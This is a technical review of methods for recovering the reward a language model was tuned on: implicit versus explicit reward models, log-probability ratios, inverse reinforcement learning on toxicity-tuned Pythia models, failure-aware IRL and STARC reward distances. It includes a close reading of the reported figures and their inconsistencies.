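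The five other datasets differed from the training data in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another they kept the prompts the same and had a different language model write the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

The weakness also affected later training. Each reward was used to choose between new responses from a small model, which was then tuned further on those choices. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

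*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. The researchers trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with the same data and Bradley–Terry loss, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. One set of experiments used general chat responses from UltraFeedback, and another used solutions to maths problems from RewardMATH. The table shows average accuracy.

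| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different set of maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

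The implicit reward did worst relative to the explicit one when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. It did better when rewards trained on chat were applied to maths and code. "Out of distribution" covers both of these very different situations, and the implicit reward isn't always the weaker choice.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They trained the explicit and implicit rewards to prefer agreement, and both ranked these responses perfectly. After the responses were paraphrased, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned to rank the paraphrases in reverse, since failing to recognise them would have given about 50%.

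The difference arises because an explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens. Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so training an explicit reward model to score one higher also raises the score of the other. With the implicit reward, making "Yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "Certainly", so training that rewards one way of agreeing can lower the score of another.

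Razin and colleagues derived this effect for a simplified case in which training changes only the network's last layer. If the responses are also one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50%. They found a similar pattern in experiments that trained the whole network and used longer responses.

They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also write good responses. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, although the models never wrote one themselves. This is possible because the ratio measures relative change. A correct answer that becomes ten times more likely gets a high score even if its probability rises only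 from one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

On held-out chat data, Lin and colleagues found no overall difference between the rewards, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. They used different models and training settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on these. Both studies tested the rewards against human or AI preferences, whereas reward recovery aims to match whatever reward the developer used. Still, the paraphrase result matters for auditors. If a ratio gives "I can't help with that" a high score, they can't tell from that score alone whether the true reward is high for refusals in general or tuning just favoured those words. Scoring several phrasings of each response would help to distinguish the two.

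### Models tuned by reinforcement learning on a known reward

There is less reason to trust the ratio for models tuned with PPO than with DPO, because PPO raises the reward of sampled responses without fitting the ratio to anything. One could test the ratio directly by tuning a model with PPO on a known reward, calculating the ratio for many responses, and correlating it with the reward within each prompt. No such test seems to have been published, but two studies come close.

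Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a large preference model instead of human judges to decide the correct choice in each of a fixed set of response pairs. They tuned some language models directly on these pairs. Other models generated their own responses during tuning, as in PPO, and a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs judged those responses. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, for both groups of models, so the main difference was where the responses came from.

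The researchers then used each model's log-probability ratio to predict the large preference model's choices on the fixed pairs. Accuracy reached 60% to 70% for the models tuned directly on those pairs. It stayed at or slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, for the models that learned from their own responses, even though the large preference model rated these models' responses higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model learning from its own responses keeps changing the data it learns from, so it never gets good at judging any fixed set.

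This is the most discouraging result for using the ratio to recover a reward function. Errors by the smaller preference model can't easily explain the result, since that model agreed with the large one on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs. But the fixed pairs contained text that the tuned models might never have written. The ratio could still be informative about responses like those in training, which would fit the earlier point that PPO changes the probability of other text only as a side effect.

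Hamidieh and colleagues used PPO to tune copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on different known reward models, then tested whether combining the copies could predict the result of tuning on a new reward. They approximated the new reward by a weighted sum of the copies' log-probability ratios, and used the same weights to combine the copies' probabilities. When the new reward was a mixture of the original ones, the combined model achieved between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from actual PPO training, so the ratios must carry useful information about the rewards that produced them. The study's main results don't show how closely each copy's ratio matches its own reward.

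Another of its findings makes any single ratio harder to interpret. Hamidieh and colleagues took ten copies tuned with PPO on very different reward models and tried to reconstruct each copy's ratio from the other nine ratios, and each reward from the other nine rewards. The ratios were easier to reconstruct in all ten cases. The researchers also tuned 20 copies on simple properties of text, such as readability or noun density, and found that the ratios varied in about half as many independent ways as the rewards did.

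Different rewards thus change a model in partly similar ways. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the base model may have only a few habits that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may encourage some of the same useful behaviour. In the first case, an auditor could conclude from a high ratio for bulleted lists that the reward favoured them, when almost any tuning would have produced more lists. The auditor could check for this by tuning the same base model on an unrelated reward and subtracting that model's ratio.

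The training algorithm can also remove information about the reward's scale, in which case knowing $\beta$ is not enough to recover it. The 20 copies in the second set learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole reward by ten would therefore not change the training, even with $\beta$ fixed. DPO similarly uses only which response won, not by how much.

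### Comparing released models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, noticed a difference between reward models built on two public families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". To find the source of the difference, the researchers applied the ratio to the underlying language models, treating Llama as though it were Gemma tuned on a hidden reward.

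The plain log-probability ratio gave poor results, because it can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. If a meaningless token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, its ratio is 13.8. A word that goes from 10% to 50% has a ratio of only 1.6, although this change is far more noticeable. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

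$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second model give to the token. The word's score is now 0.48, while the meaningless token's is less than 0.00001. This makes the ranking readable, but the score now measures how much each token contributes to the visible difference between the models instead of estimating the reward. A response with a high reward and a low probability therefore gets a score near zero. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous responses would want the plain ratio despite its noise.

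To check the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompt format as in training, those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens. This shows that the score can detect a known change between two versions of one model. However, the change was strong, the answers were single words, and the training used examples instead of a reward.

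In the comparison between families, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token for Llama 3.2 3B relative to the smallest Gemma 2 model. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

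These results describe a difference between two model families, not the effect of tuning on either. Llama isn't a tuned version of Gemma, so no developer used the "reward" that would turn one into the other. The compared models were all instruction-tuned, but the researchers found the same split in the pretrained versions' probabilities, so at least part of the difference existed before tuning.

The study bears on reward recovery in another way, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. In a separate series of experiments, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference, but both models still differed from a third, Qwen. So the reward used in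 RLHF can contain preferences that come from the reward model's pretraining rather than from the people who compared responses. An auditor's method may therefore be working correctly even when it recovers a preference that nobody intended to reward.

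## A first test on small models trained to avoid toxic language

Joselowitz and colleagues tested whether IRL can recover a known reward from a language model's text alone, without calculating probability ratios. They first posted the work in October 2024 and presented a revised version at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025. They trained a new reward model to score the tuned model's responses above the base model's. They report that the recovered rewards classify toxic text about as well as the true reward, and reduce toxicity about as much when used for training. The recovery process also used human toxicity labels, so it is less clear how much of this success came from the tuned model.

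### The models, the reward and the fitting method

The researchers used two very small models from Pythia, a family of open language models designed for interpretability research. One has 70 million parameters (70M) and the other has 410 million (410M). Both had already been fine-tuned once on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

The true reward was the negated score of a toxicity classifier, so less toxic text received a higher reward. The researchers tuned both models on this reward using PPO with a KL penalty, whose strength $\beta$ started at 0.035 for the 70M model and 0.1 for the 410M model. The first author published a tuned 410M model, *pythia-410m-roberta-lr_8e7-kl_01-steps_12000-rlhf-model*, on Hugging Face under the account jaredjoss, with the same learning rate and number of training steps as in the paper.

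To recover the reward, the researchers pair a non-toxic response from the tuned model, $o^+$, with a toxic response from the base model to the same prompt, $o^-$. The recovered reward is a weighted sum:

$$\hat R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$$

Here $h(o)$ is the list of numbers that represents the text $o$ inside the base model, $w$ holds one weight for each number, and $b$ is a constant. The base model stays frozen, so training changes only $w$ and $b$. The loss for each pair depends on the gap between the two scores, $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$:

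$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\; -2x)$$

The loss is $-x$ when the non-toxic response has the higher score and $-2x$ when the toxic one does, where $x$ is the non-toxic response's score minus the toxic one's. Raising $x$ always lowers the loss, but it lowers it twice as fast when the toxic response scores higher, so those pairs have more influence on training.

The paper also includes a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which for language models would normally require tuning a new model in every round. The procedure described in the training details takes much less computation. It runs for up to 60 short epochs, each of which updates the weights using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences.

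Nobody can learn much by reading the weights, because the numbers in $h(o)$ aren't labelled with readable features such as sentiment and relevance. Joselowitz and colleagues mention these features and hope the weights will show what a model has learned to value. An auditor would instead have to score test sentences with the recovered reward to learn what it favours.

### A toy task with adjectives

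The researchers first tried the method on 500 short sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half of them with a toxic adjective. They fine-tuned the 70M model on these sentences so that it would produce both kinds. They then tuned it with a reward of 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one, −0.3 for both and 0 for neither, adding random noise of up to ±0.2 to every value except the 0.

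Before this tuning, 151 of 500 completions contained a toxic adjective from the training list, 217 contained a non-toxic one, and 132 contained neither, often because the model had made up a word. Afterwards, 499 contained a non-toxic adjective and none contained a toxic one.

The researchers then used the recovered reward to classify the original 500 sentences. Its precision was 0.73, so 73% of the sentences it assigned to the target class belonged there. Its recall was 0.92, so it found 92% of the sentences in that class. With 250 sentences in each class, these figures imply that it correctly classified 229 of one class and 167 of the other, or 79% overall. The researchers describe the high recall as skill at identifying non-toxic text, so the target class was presumably the non-toxic one. In that case, the recovered reward misclassified a third of the toxic sentences as non-toxic.

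They also compared the sentence rankings from the two rewards using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The result was 0.40, but even a perfect separation of the two classes would have scored only about 0.5 if the comparison included the random noise in the true rewards. About half of all possible sentence pairs come from the same class, where the true rewards differ only by that noise.

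When the researchers kept the non-toxic examples fixed and gradually added toxic ones, the method's precision rose from 0.64 to a peak of 0.77. When they kept the toxic examples fixed and added non-toxic ones, precision fell. They suggest that the extra non-toxic examples were redundant, and recommend collecting varied examples with a clear contrast rather than many similar ones.

The researchers lost some information about the reward by using only the base model's toxic completions in the pairs. They left out the other 349, including the 132 that contained neither kind of adjective. The true reward places completions of this kind between toxic and non-toxic ones, and tuning almost eliminated them, but the recovered reward was fitted without this information.

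After tuning, the number of different non-toxic adjectives in the model's outputs also fell from 50 to 31, although the reward was the same for all of them apart from the noise. A method that learns a reward function from these outputs could assign higher rewards to the 31 remaining adjectives than to the rest.

### Accuracy and retraining in the main experiment

The main experiment used 2,000 online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, half of them labelled toxic, with 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The researchers report that the recovered reward classified 84.15% of comments correctly for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model, slightly better than the true reward in both cases.

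They also ran a retraining test and measured toxicity with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw out toxic text. The table shows the probability of a toxic response and how it varied across 15 random seeds.

| Model | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Tuned on the true reward | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
| Tuned on the recovered reward | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
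| Tuned on a reward recovered after poor RLHF | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison in which the original tuning had barely changed the models.

For the 70M model, the recovered reward halved the rate of toxic responses, as the true reward had. Its slight advantage over the true reward is smaller than the variation between runs. The 410M result is much weaker evidence, because even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, and a recovered reward could match that without being very good.

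The small change in the 410M model also shows that real tuning can fall far short of the ideal. If toxic responses had a reward 1 point lower than non-toxic ones, and $\beta$ were still 0.1, a perfectly tuned model would have cut the odds of a toxic response by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The actual odds fell by about 8%. Someone who assumed perfect tuning would infer a reward gap of roughly 0.01. Yet the paper's example sentences score between about −4 and 5 under the true reward, and most of the toxic ones score several points below the polite ones.

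### Why the accuracy figures disagree

An appendix to the paper breaks down the results on the 500 test comments, and the totals are lower than the headline figures.

| Recovered reward | Non-toxic comments correct | Toxic comments correct | Overall | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 99.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% | 84.15% |
| 410M | 74.0% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 88.52% |

For the 70M model, the recovered reward thus missed half of the toxic comments. The abstract gives a different figure, "up to 85%", which matches the appendix's result for the 410M model better than the headline result. Neither headline percentage corresponds to a whole number of comments out of 500, so they may be averages or come from a different set.

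The breakdown also lets us check the claim that the recovered rewards outperform the true one. For the 410M model, the recovered and true rewards classified 72.0% of the test comments the same way. Only the recovered reward was right on 14.6%, and only the true reward was right on the remaining 13.4%. The true reward's accuracy was therefore about 83.4%, just below the 84.6% of the 410M model's recovered reward but well above the 74.6% of the 70M model's.

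Part of the problem is that the researchers classify a comment as non-toxic if its recovered reward is above zero, but the loss does not determine where zero should be. The constant $b$ is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could change many classifications.

The reward recovered from the 70M model gave non-toxic comments an average score of 11.06 and toxic ones 1.07, so a cutoff of zero is too low and many toxic comments score above it. For the 410M model, the averages were 7.10 and −18.63, so zero is too high and many harmless comments score below it. If the scores in each class roughly follow a bell curve, a cutoff between the two averages would give an accuracy of about 83% for the 70M model and 91% for the 410M model. The headline figures would be plausible if the researchers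 had used better cutoffs than zero.

The same misplaced cutoff explains much of the disagreement with the true reward. The true reward classified 179 of the 500 test comments as toxic, while the 410M model's recovered reward classified 303 that way, so the two could have agreed on at most about 75% of the comments, even if they had ranked them identically.

For reward recovery, how the reward ranks comments matters more than where the cutoff falls, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the result of ideal tuning. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a random non-toxic comment would score above a random toxic one about 91% of the time with the 70M model's recovered reward and 97% with the 410M model's. Both rewards therefore contain a good deal of information about toxicity, even though the 70M model's reward has poor classification accuracy.

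### How the recovered rewards respond to changes in wording

Joselowitz and colleagues also edited some comments and recorded how each reward changed. Their edits included paraphrasing a polite notice about deleting a page, removing an insult from a request, and adding insults to a comment about medieval history.

| Edit | True reward | Recovered, 70M | Recovered, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite notice paraphrased | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
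| Insult removed | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
| Insults added | 5.19 → −1.92 | 15.87 → 1.77 | 16.02 → −9.58 |

Both recovered rewards rose when the researchers removed the insult and fell when they added insults, as the true reward did. But the reward recovered from the 70M model barely rose after the removal, and it was still positive for the comment with added insults.

The paraphrase is more troubling because it hardly changed the true reward but cut both recovered rewards by more than half. The recovered rewards must therefore also respond to wording that has little to do with toxicity. A model tuned on them might start to favour phrasings that the true reward would not have encouraged. These are individual examples, though, and do not show how often this would happen.

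### What the loss leaves undetermined

The printed loss also has no minimum, so it does not determine the scale of the recovered reward. Suppose some weights give three pairs gaps of 3, 1 and −1. The losses are −3, −1 and 2, for a total of −2. Doubling the weights lowers the total to −4, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to −20, without changing the ranking of the texts. Training can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by making the weights larger, and the final scale depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

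The printed loss rewards widening a gap of 50 just as much as widening a gap of 0.1, whereas the max-margin loss that Patel and colleagues later used drops to zero once the gap reaches the chosen margin. If all pairs are in the right order, the printed loss pushes the weights towards the average difference between the non-toxic and toxic texts' representations.

The researchers may have trained with a different loss from the one they printed. In their training details, they list a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both set to 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model, but the printed formula has a factor of 2 and no margin. They also list a non-negativity constraint, which could mean that they stopped the loss from going below zero. The loss would then have a minimum, but the scale of the recovered reward would depend on the margin they chose. With either loss, the size of the scores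 doesn't show how strongly the true reward penalised toxicity.

### Many rewards with similar performance

Among 60 rewards recovered from the 70M model, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight with similar accuracy but different weights. Some of the eight gave toxic comments especially low scores, some gave non-toxic comments especially high ones, and others favoured overall precision. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer could choose the reward that best suits a particular task.

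If eight candidate reward functions fit the evidence equally well but differ in how heavily they penalize a toxic comment, an auditor cannot tell which is closest to the one the developer used.

Some of the differences may not be real. Suppose one reward gives non-toxic comments an average of 5 and toxic ones −15, and a second adds 10 to every score, making the averages 15 and −5. Both have the same loss, and ideal tuning would produce the same model from either, even though the first appears to punish toxicity and the second to favour harmless text.

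The 60 rewards also appear to be snapshots from the 60 epochs of a single training run. Two models retrained on recovered rewards support this. The one that jaredjoss released as *pythia-70m-irl-29eps-01-rlhf-model* seems to use the reward from epoch 29, and the larger *pythia-410m-irl-6eps-15reps-rlhf-model* the reward from epoch 6. Snapshots from one run share their starting weights and much of their training, so they probably cover only a small part of the range of rewards that would fit the data. Separate runs with different starting weights and different pairs would give a better estimate of that range. Bou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead.

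Choosing one epoch from many can also inflate the results. If the researchers picked the epoch with the best accuracy on the test comments, that accuracy was partly luck and would probably be lower on new comments.

### When the original tuning had little effect

The researchers also applied the method to models whose RLHF had gone badly. Most of the models' toxicity scores had hardly changed after this tuning.

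The rewards recovered from these models were nearly useless as toxicity classifiers. The 70M model's reward classified every test comment as non-toxic, for an accuracy of 50%. The 410M model's reward correctly classified 97.6% of the non-toxic comments but only 18.4% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Retraining on the 70M model's recovered reward made the model more toxic than before tuning, while retraining on the 410M model's left toxicity about the same as before tuning.

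Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that IRL can test whether RLHF worked. This is reasonable in principle, because two models that behave alike provide no evidence of a reward. But the researchers diagnosed the problem without IRL, using the simpler method of comparing toxicity scores before and after tuning. IRL would be more useful if nobody knew which property to measure, but these experiments did not test that situation.

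A failed recovery is also easy to overlook, because the resulting reward still gives definite scores. For the 70M model, toxic and non-toxic comments averaged about 406 and 407, and the order was not meaningful. The scores also passed one of the researchers' robustness tests, but only because they were so far from zero that adding random noise barely changed the classifications. An auditor would learn more by checking pairwise accuracy on new outputs, which should be close to 50% if the recovery has failed.

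Even then, the auditor could not tell whether the developer had tuned the model badly or used a reward unrelated to toxicity, since the model would be about as toxic as before in both cases.

### Whether the signal came from the tuned model or from human labels

Joselowitz and colleagues describe the method's training data in two different ways. In their account of the method, the data are pairs of responses from the tuned and base models, and the method is meant to learn the reward from the differences between the two models. In the details of the main experiment, each epoch uses 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, the same size as the labelled Jigsaw training set. They add that they want to learn "a reward model for perfect demonstrations".

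Going by the second description, the method seems to have used comments labelled non-toxic in place of an ideally tuned model's outputs, and comments labelled toxic in place of the base model's. If so, the method trained an ordinary toxicity classifier on human labels, and it could reach the same accuracy even if no model had been tuned.

Pairing actual model outputs would not fully solve this problem, because the researchers describe the tuned model's outputs as non-toxic and the base model's as toxic. If they selected the outputs to fit that description, the labels again determine the learned reward. Even if tuning had failed completely and left the two models identical, pairing non-toxic outputs from one with toxic outputs from the other would still produce a reward that penalises toxicity.

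The size of the change in the 410M model also suggests that labels played a large part. Suppose one response is drawn at random from the base model and one from the trained model, and only pairs with exactly one toxic response are kept. The base model would have written the toxic response in 66% of these pairs at 70M and 52% at 410M, which is close to chance. These figures assume that the toxicity probabilities in the retraining table are shares of toxic responses, and they ignore differences between prompts. If the rewards had been learned from such pairs, the 410M model's should have been much worse at detecting toxicity than the 70M model's, but they were better.

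The results after poor RLHF complicate this explanation. If every run had used labelled comments as its signal, bad tuning would not have affected the recovered rewards, yet the rewards recovered after poor RLHF failed. The researchers attribute the failure to outputs that mixed toxic and non-toxic content, so these runs probably did use text from the models. The simplest explanation for both results is that the successful runs used cleanly labelled text and the failed runs used unfiltered outputs. The comparison between good and poor RLHF would then mainly reflect the difference in training data.

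This also affects the retraining test, because any reasonably good toxicity classifier can serve as a reward for making a model less toxic, even if it doesn't resemble the developer's reward. The 70M model's improvement therefore shows that the recovered reward was useful for training, but not that the method learned it from the tuned model.

The toy task provides better evidence that recovery is possible, because tuning eliminated toxic adjectives from the model's completions. Even random pairs would have contained a strong signal, although the researchers again used labels to choose them. Two further experiments could separate the sources of information in the main study. One would train the recovered reward on random, unfiltered outputs from both models, and the other on the labelled comments alone. If the second produced an accurate reward and the first did not, the method would have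 learned about toxicity from the people who labelled the comments.

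## Giving more weight to the examples the reward gets wrong

Five of the researchers who ran the toxicity experiments later developed a method called failure-aware IRL. Patel and colleagues posted the work in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They argue that ordinary IRL wastes information by treating all pairs of outputs alike. They consider the most informative pairs to be *failures*, which are pairs that the reward learned so far ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method identifies failures during training and gives them extra weight.

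The researchers also correct two weaknesses of the earlier experiments. They pair a response from the base model with one from the tuned model to the same prompt, and treat the tuned model's response as preferred whether or not it is less toxic. They also choose the classification cutoff on the training data instead of setting it at zero.

### How failure-aware IRL works

Patel and colleagues tuned four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, using PPO with a KL penalty. A toxicity classifier served as the true reward. They then collected 20,000 pairs of responses per model family. The prompts came from the more toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts.

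The recovered reward is the sum of a base reward, which learns from all pairs, and a correction, which learns only from failures:

$$\hat R(o) = R_D(o) + R_F(o)$$

The paper describes both parts as weighted sums of the numbers that represent a text. Their total would then also be a weighted sum, and the split would affect only the course of training. But in the experiments, the researchers used a small two-layer neural network, which can represent more complicated rewards.

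Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of pairs and calculate $\Delta$, the score of the tuned model's output minus that of the base model's output, for each.
2. Flag the failures.
3. Calculate the ordinary loss on the whole batch and a stricter loss on a sample of the failures.
4. Adjust the reward to lower the combined loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_F \rVert^2$, where the last term discourages large weights $w_F$ in the correction.
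5. Reduce $\lambda$, update the definition of a failure, and repeat.

The researchers built the method on two standard losses. The max-margin version targets a reward gap $\Delta$ of at least 0.8 in ordinary pairs and a larger gap in failures. The max-entropy version uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, which matches the Bradley–Terry model when the *temperature* $\tau$ is 1. Failures get a lower temperature or a larger weight. The failure weight $\lambda$ starts at 10 and decays exponentially.

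There are also two ways to find failures. The *self-supervised* variant flags a pair when $\Delta$ falls below a threshold, so it needs only the two models' outputs. The *label-based* variant also needs toxicity labels, and flags a pair if a toxic text scores above zero or a non-toxic text scores below zero. The label-based variant's choice of failures is partly arbitrary, because the loss on pairs still doesn't determine where zero should be. An auditor who doesn't know what the reward was about could use only the self-supervised variant.

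Patel and colleagues intend training to move from clear errors to subtle ones. But in the self-supervised runs, the share of pairs counted as failures fell from 20% to zero over 100 rounds. If the failures were always the pairs with the lowest $\Delta$, the worst errors stayed in the set longest, which is nearly the reverse of the intended order.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Patel and colleagues compare the recovered and true rewards using a version of STARC (standardised reward comparison). *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced this family of distances because simpler comparisons can mislead. For example, doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing which policies it favours, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but favour opposite policies. Accuracy on test examples is also not enough, because training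 on a reward produces new outputs that may look nothing like those examples.

A STARC distance removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and then divides each reward by its overall size. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that, in finite environments, the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the wrong reward function.

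Patel and colleagues calculate a simpler version on a sample of texts. If $\hat r$ and $r^*$ list the recovered and true rewards of those texts,

$$\text{STARC} = \lVert \hat s - s^* \rVert_1, \qquad s = \frac{r - \bar r}{\lVert r - \bar r \rVert_1}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Subtracting the average removes any shift, and dividing by that sum removes the scale. The result runs from 0 for rewards that agree perfectly to 2 for exact opposites. For unrelated rewards whose scores follow bell curves, it would be about 1.4.

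Suppose we score two toxic and two harmless texts with a true reward and three recovered ones:

| Text | True reward | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mild insult | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Curt reply | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Polite reply | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **STARC distance from the true reward** | | **0** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

For the true reward, the average is 5 and the deviations are −5, −1, 1 and 5. Dividing these by the sum of their absolute values, 12, gives −0.42, −0.08, 0.08 and 0.42. Reward A gives the same four numbers. Reward B separates toxic from harmless texts perfectly but gives a threat and a mild insult the same score, so its numbers are −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Reward C ranks the two middle texts in the wrong order, yet it is closer to the true reward than B is.

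The theorems about ranking policies don't apply to this simpler version, because it covers only the sampled texts. It also subtracts one average for all texts, so any error in the unknown constant for each prompt still adds to the distance.

An appendix to the paper gives a different formula under the same name. It rescales and shifts the true reward to fit the recovered one as closely as possible, then takes the average squared error. This version depends on scale, since doubling every recovered score quadruples the error. A method that required larger gaps could therefore look worse only because its scores were more spread out.

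### Results

The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and AUC is the chance that a random text from the preferred class scores above a random text from the other. Higher is better for both, while lower is better for STARC.

| Method | How it finds failures | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL | None | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
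| Max-entropy IRL | None | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware, max-margin | Labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware, max-entropy | Labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware, max-margin | Own margins | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware, max-entropy | Own margins | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

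Patel and colleagues write that the self-supervised variant has the lowest STARC error, up to 24% below the baselines. But in their table, the self-supervised variants have the two highest errors, and a label-based variant has the lowest. The 24% matches the drop from 0.822 to 0.628, but both of those errors belong to failure-aware variants. The best variant's error is only 11% lower than that of ordinary max-entropy IRL.

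The researchers may have accidentally swapped the STARC figures for the two kinds of variant. If so, the text is right about which variant is closest to the true reward, but the 24% is still not an improvement over a baseline.

If the table is correct, the reward that classifies best is further from the true reward than either baseline. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a STARC distance of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 with the true reward, and 0.82 to about 0.66. So the self-supervised max-entropy variant scored 4 F1 points higher than its baseline but correlated less with the true reward.

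One possible cause is that the stricter loss distorts the size of the gaps. The max-margin version counts a near-tie as a failure and requires a larger gap there than between clearly different responses. This can improve classification while making the recovered reward less accurate, as with reward B in the example.

The self-supervised variants may also have learned incidental differences between the two models' outputs, such as length or a phrase one model uses often. Toxicity labels would refocus training on the property that the true reward measured, which could explain why the label-based variants came closer to the true reward. The label-based variants would be little help to an auditor without labels. This explanation would be easier to judge if the table included the true reward's F1 and AUC.

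Still, the failure-aware reward from the self-supervised max-entropy variant learned something general about toxicity. It correctly classified 82.5% of 10,000 human-written comments from the Jigsaw dataset, against 77.0% for ordinary max-entropy IRL. It was right on 1,001 comments that the ordinary reward got wrong, and wrong on 457 that the ordinary reward got right. Most of the advantage came from obscenities and insults. Among threats, the failure-aware reward alone was right on 31 and the ordinary one alone on 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

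The researchers also tested the rewards by retraining SmolLM2-360M. Toxicity fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with an ordinary IRL reward and 4% with the true reward. They don't specify which failure-aware variant they used. If it was label-based, the labels may account for part of the improvement. If it was self-supervised, a reward may be better for training even when STARC measures it as further from the true one. Beigi and colleagues treat correlation and retraining as separate tests, because a reward can match the true one on average but differ where it most affects training.

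### Whether difficult pairs deserve more weight

A pair that the recovered reward ranks wrongly is informative if the reward has missed something. But some pairs count as errors only because the RLHF-trained model and the base model both sample their outputs at random, and the base model happened to write the response with the higher true reward.

Suppose the true rewards of two possible responses differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 1. After perfect tuning, the better response comes from the tuned model in 73% of the pairs that contain both, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers the gap of 1. The true reward itself misranks the other 27%. If a method counts those pairs twice, the fitted gap falls to 0.31, and if it counts them three times, the gap falls to −0.10, which reverses the order of the two responses. The fit infers the size of the gap from how often these apparent mistakes occur, so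 treating them as errors loses that information.

In failure-aware IRL, this bias should fade as $\lambda$ decays, but the researchers stop training early, so some of it may remain. They acknowledge that their margin-based rule "may misinterpret preference ambiguity as error".

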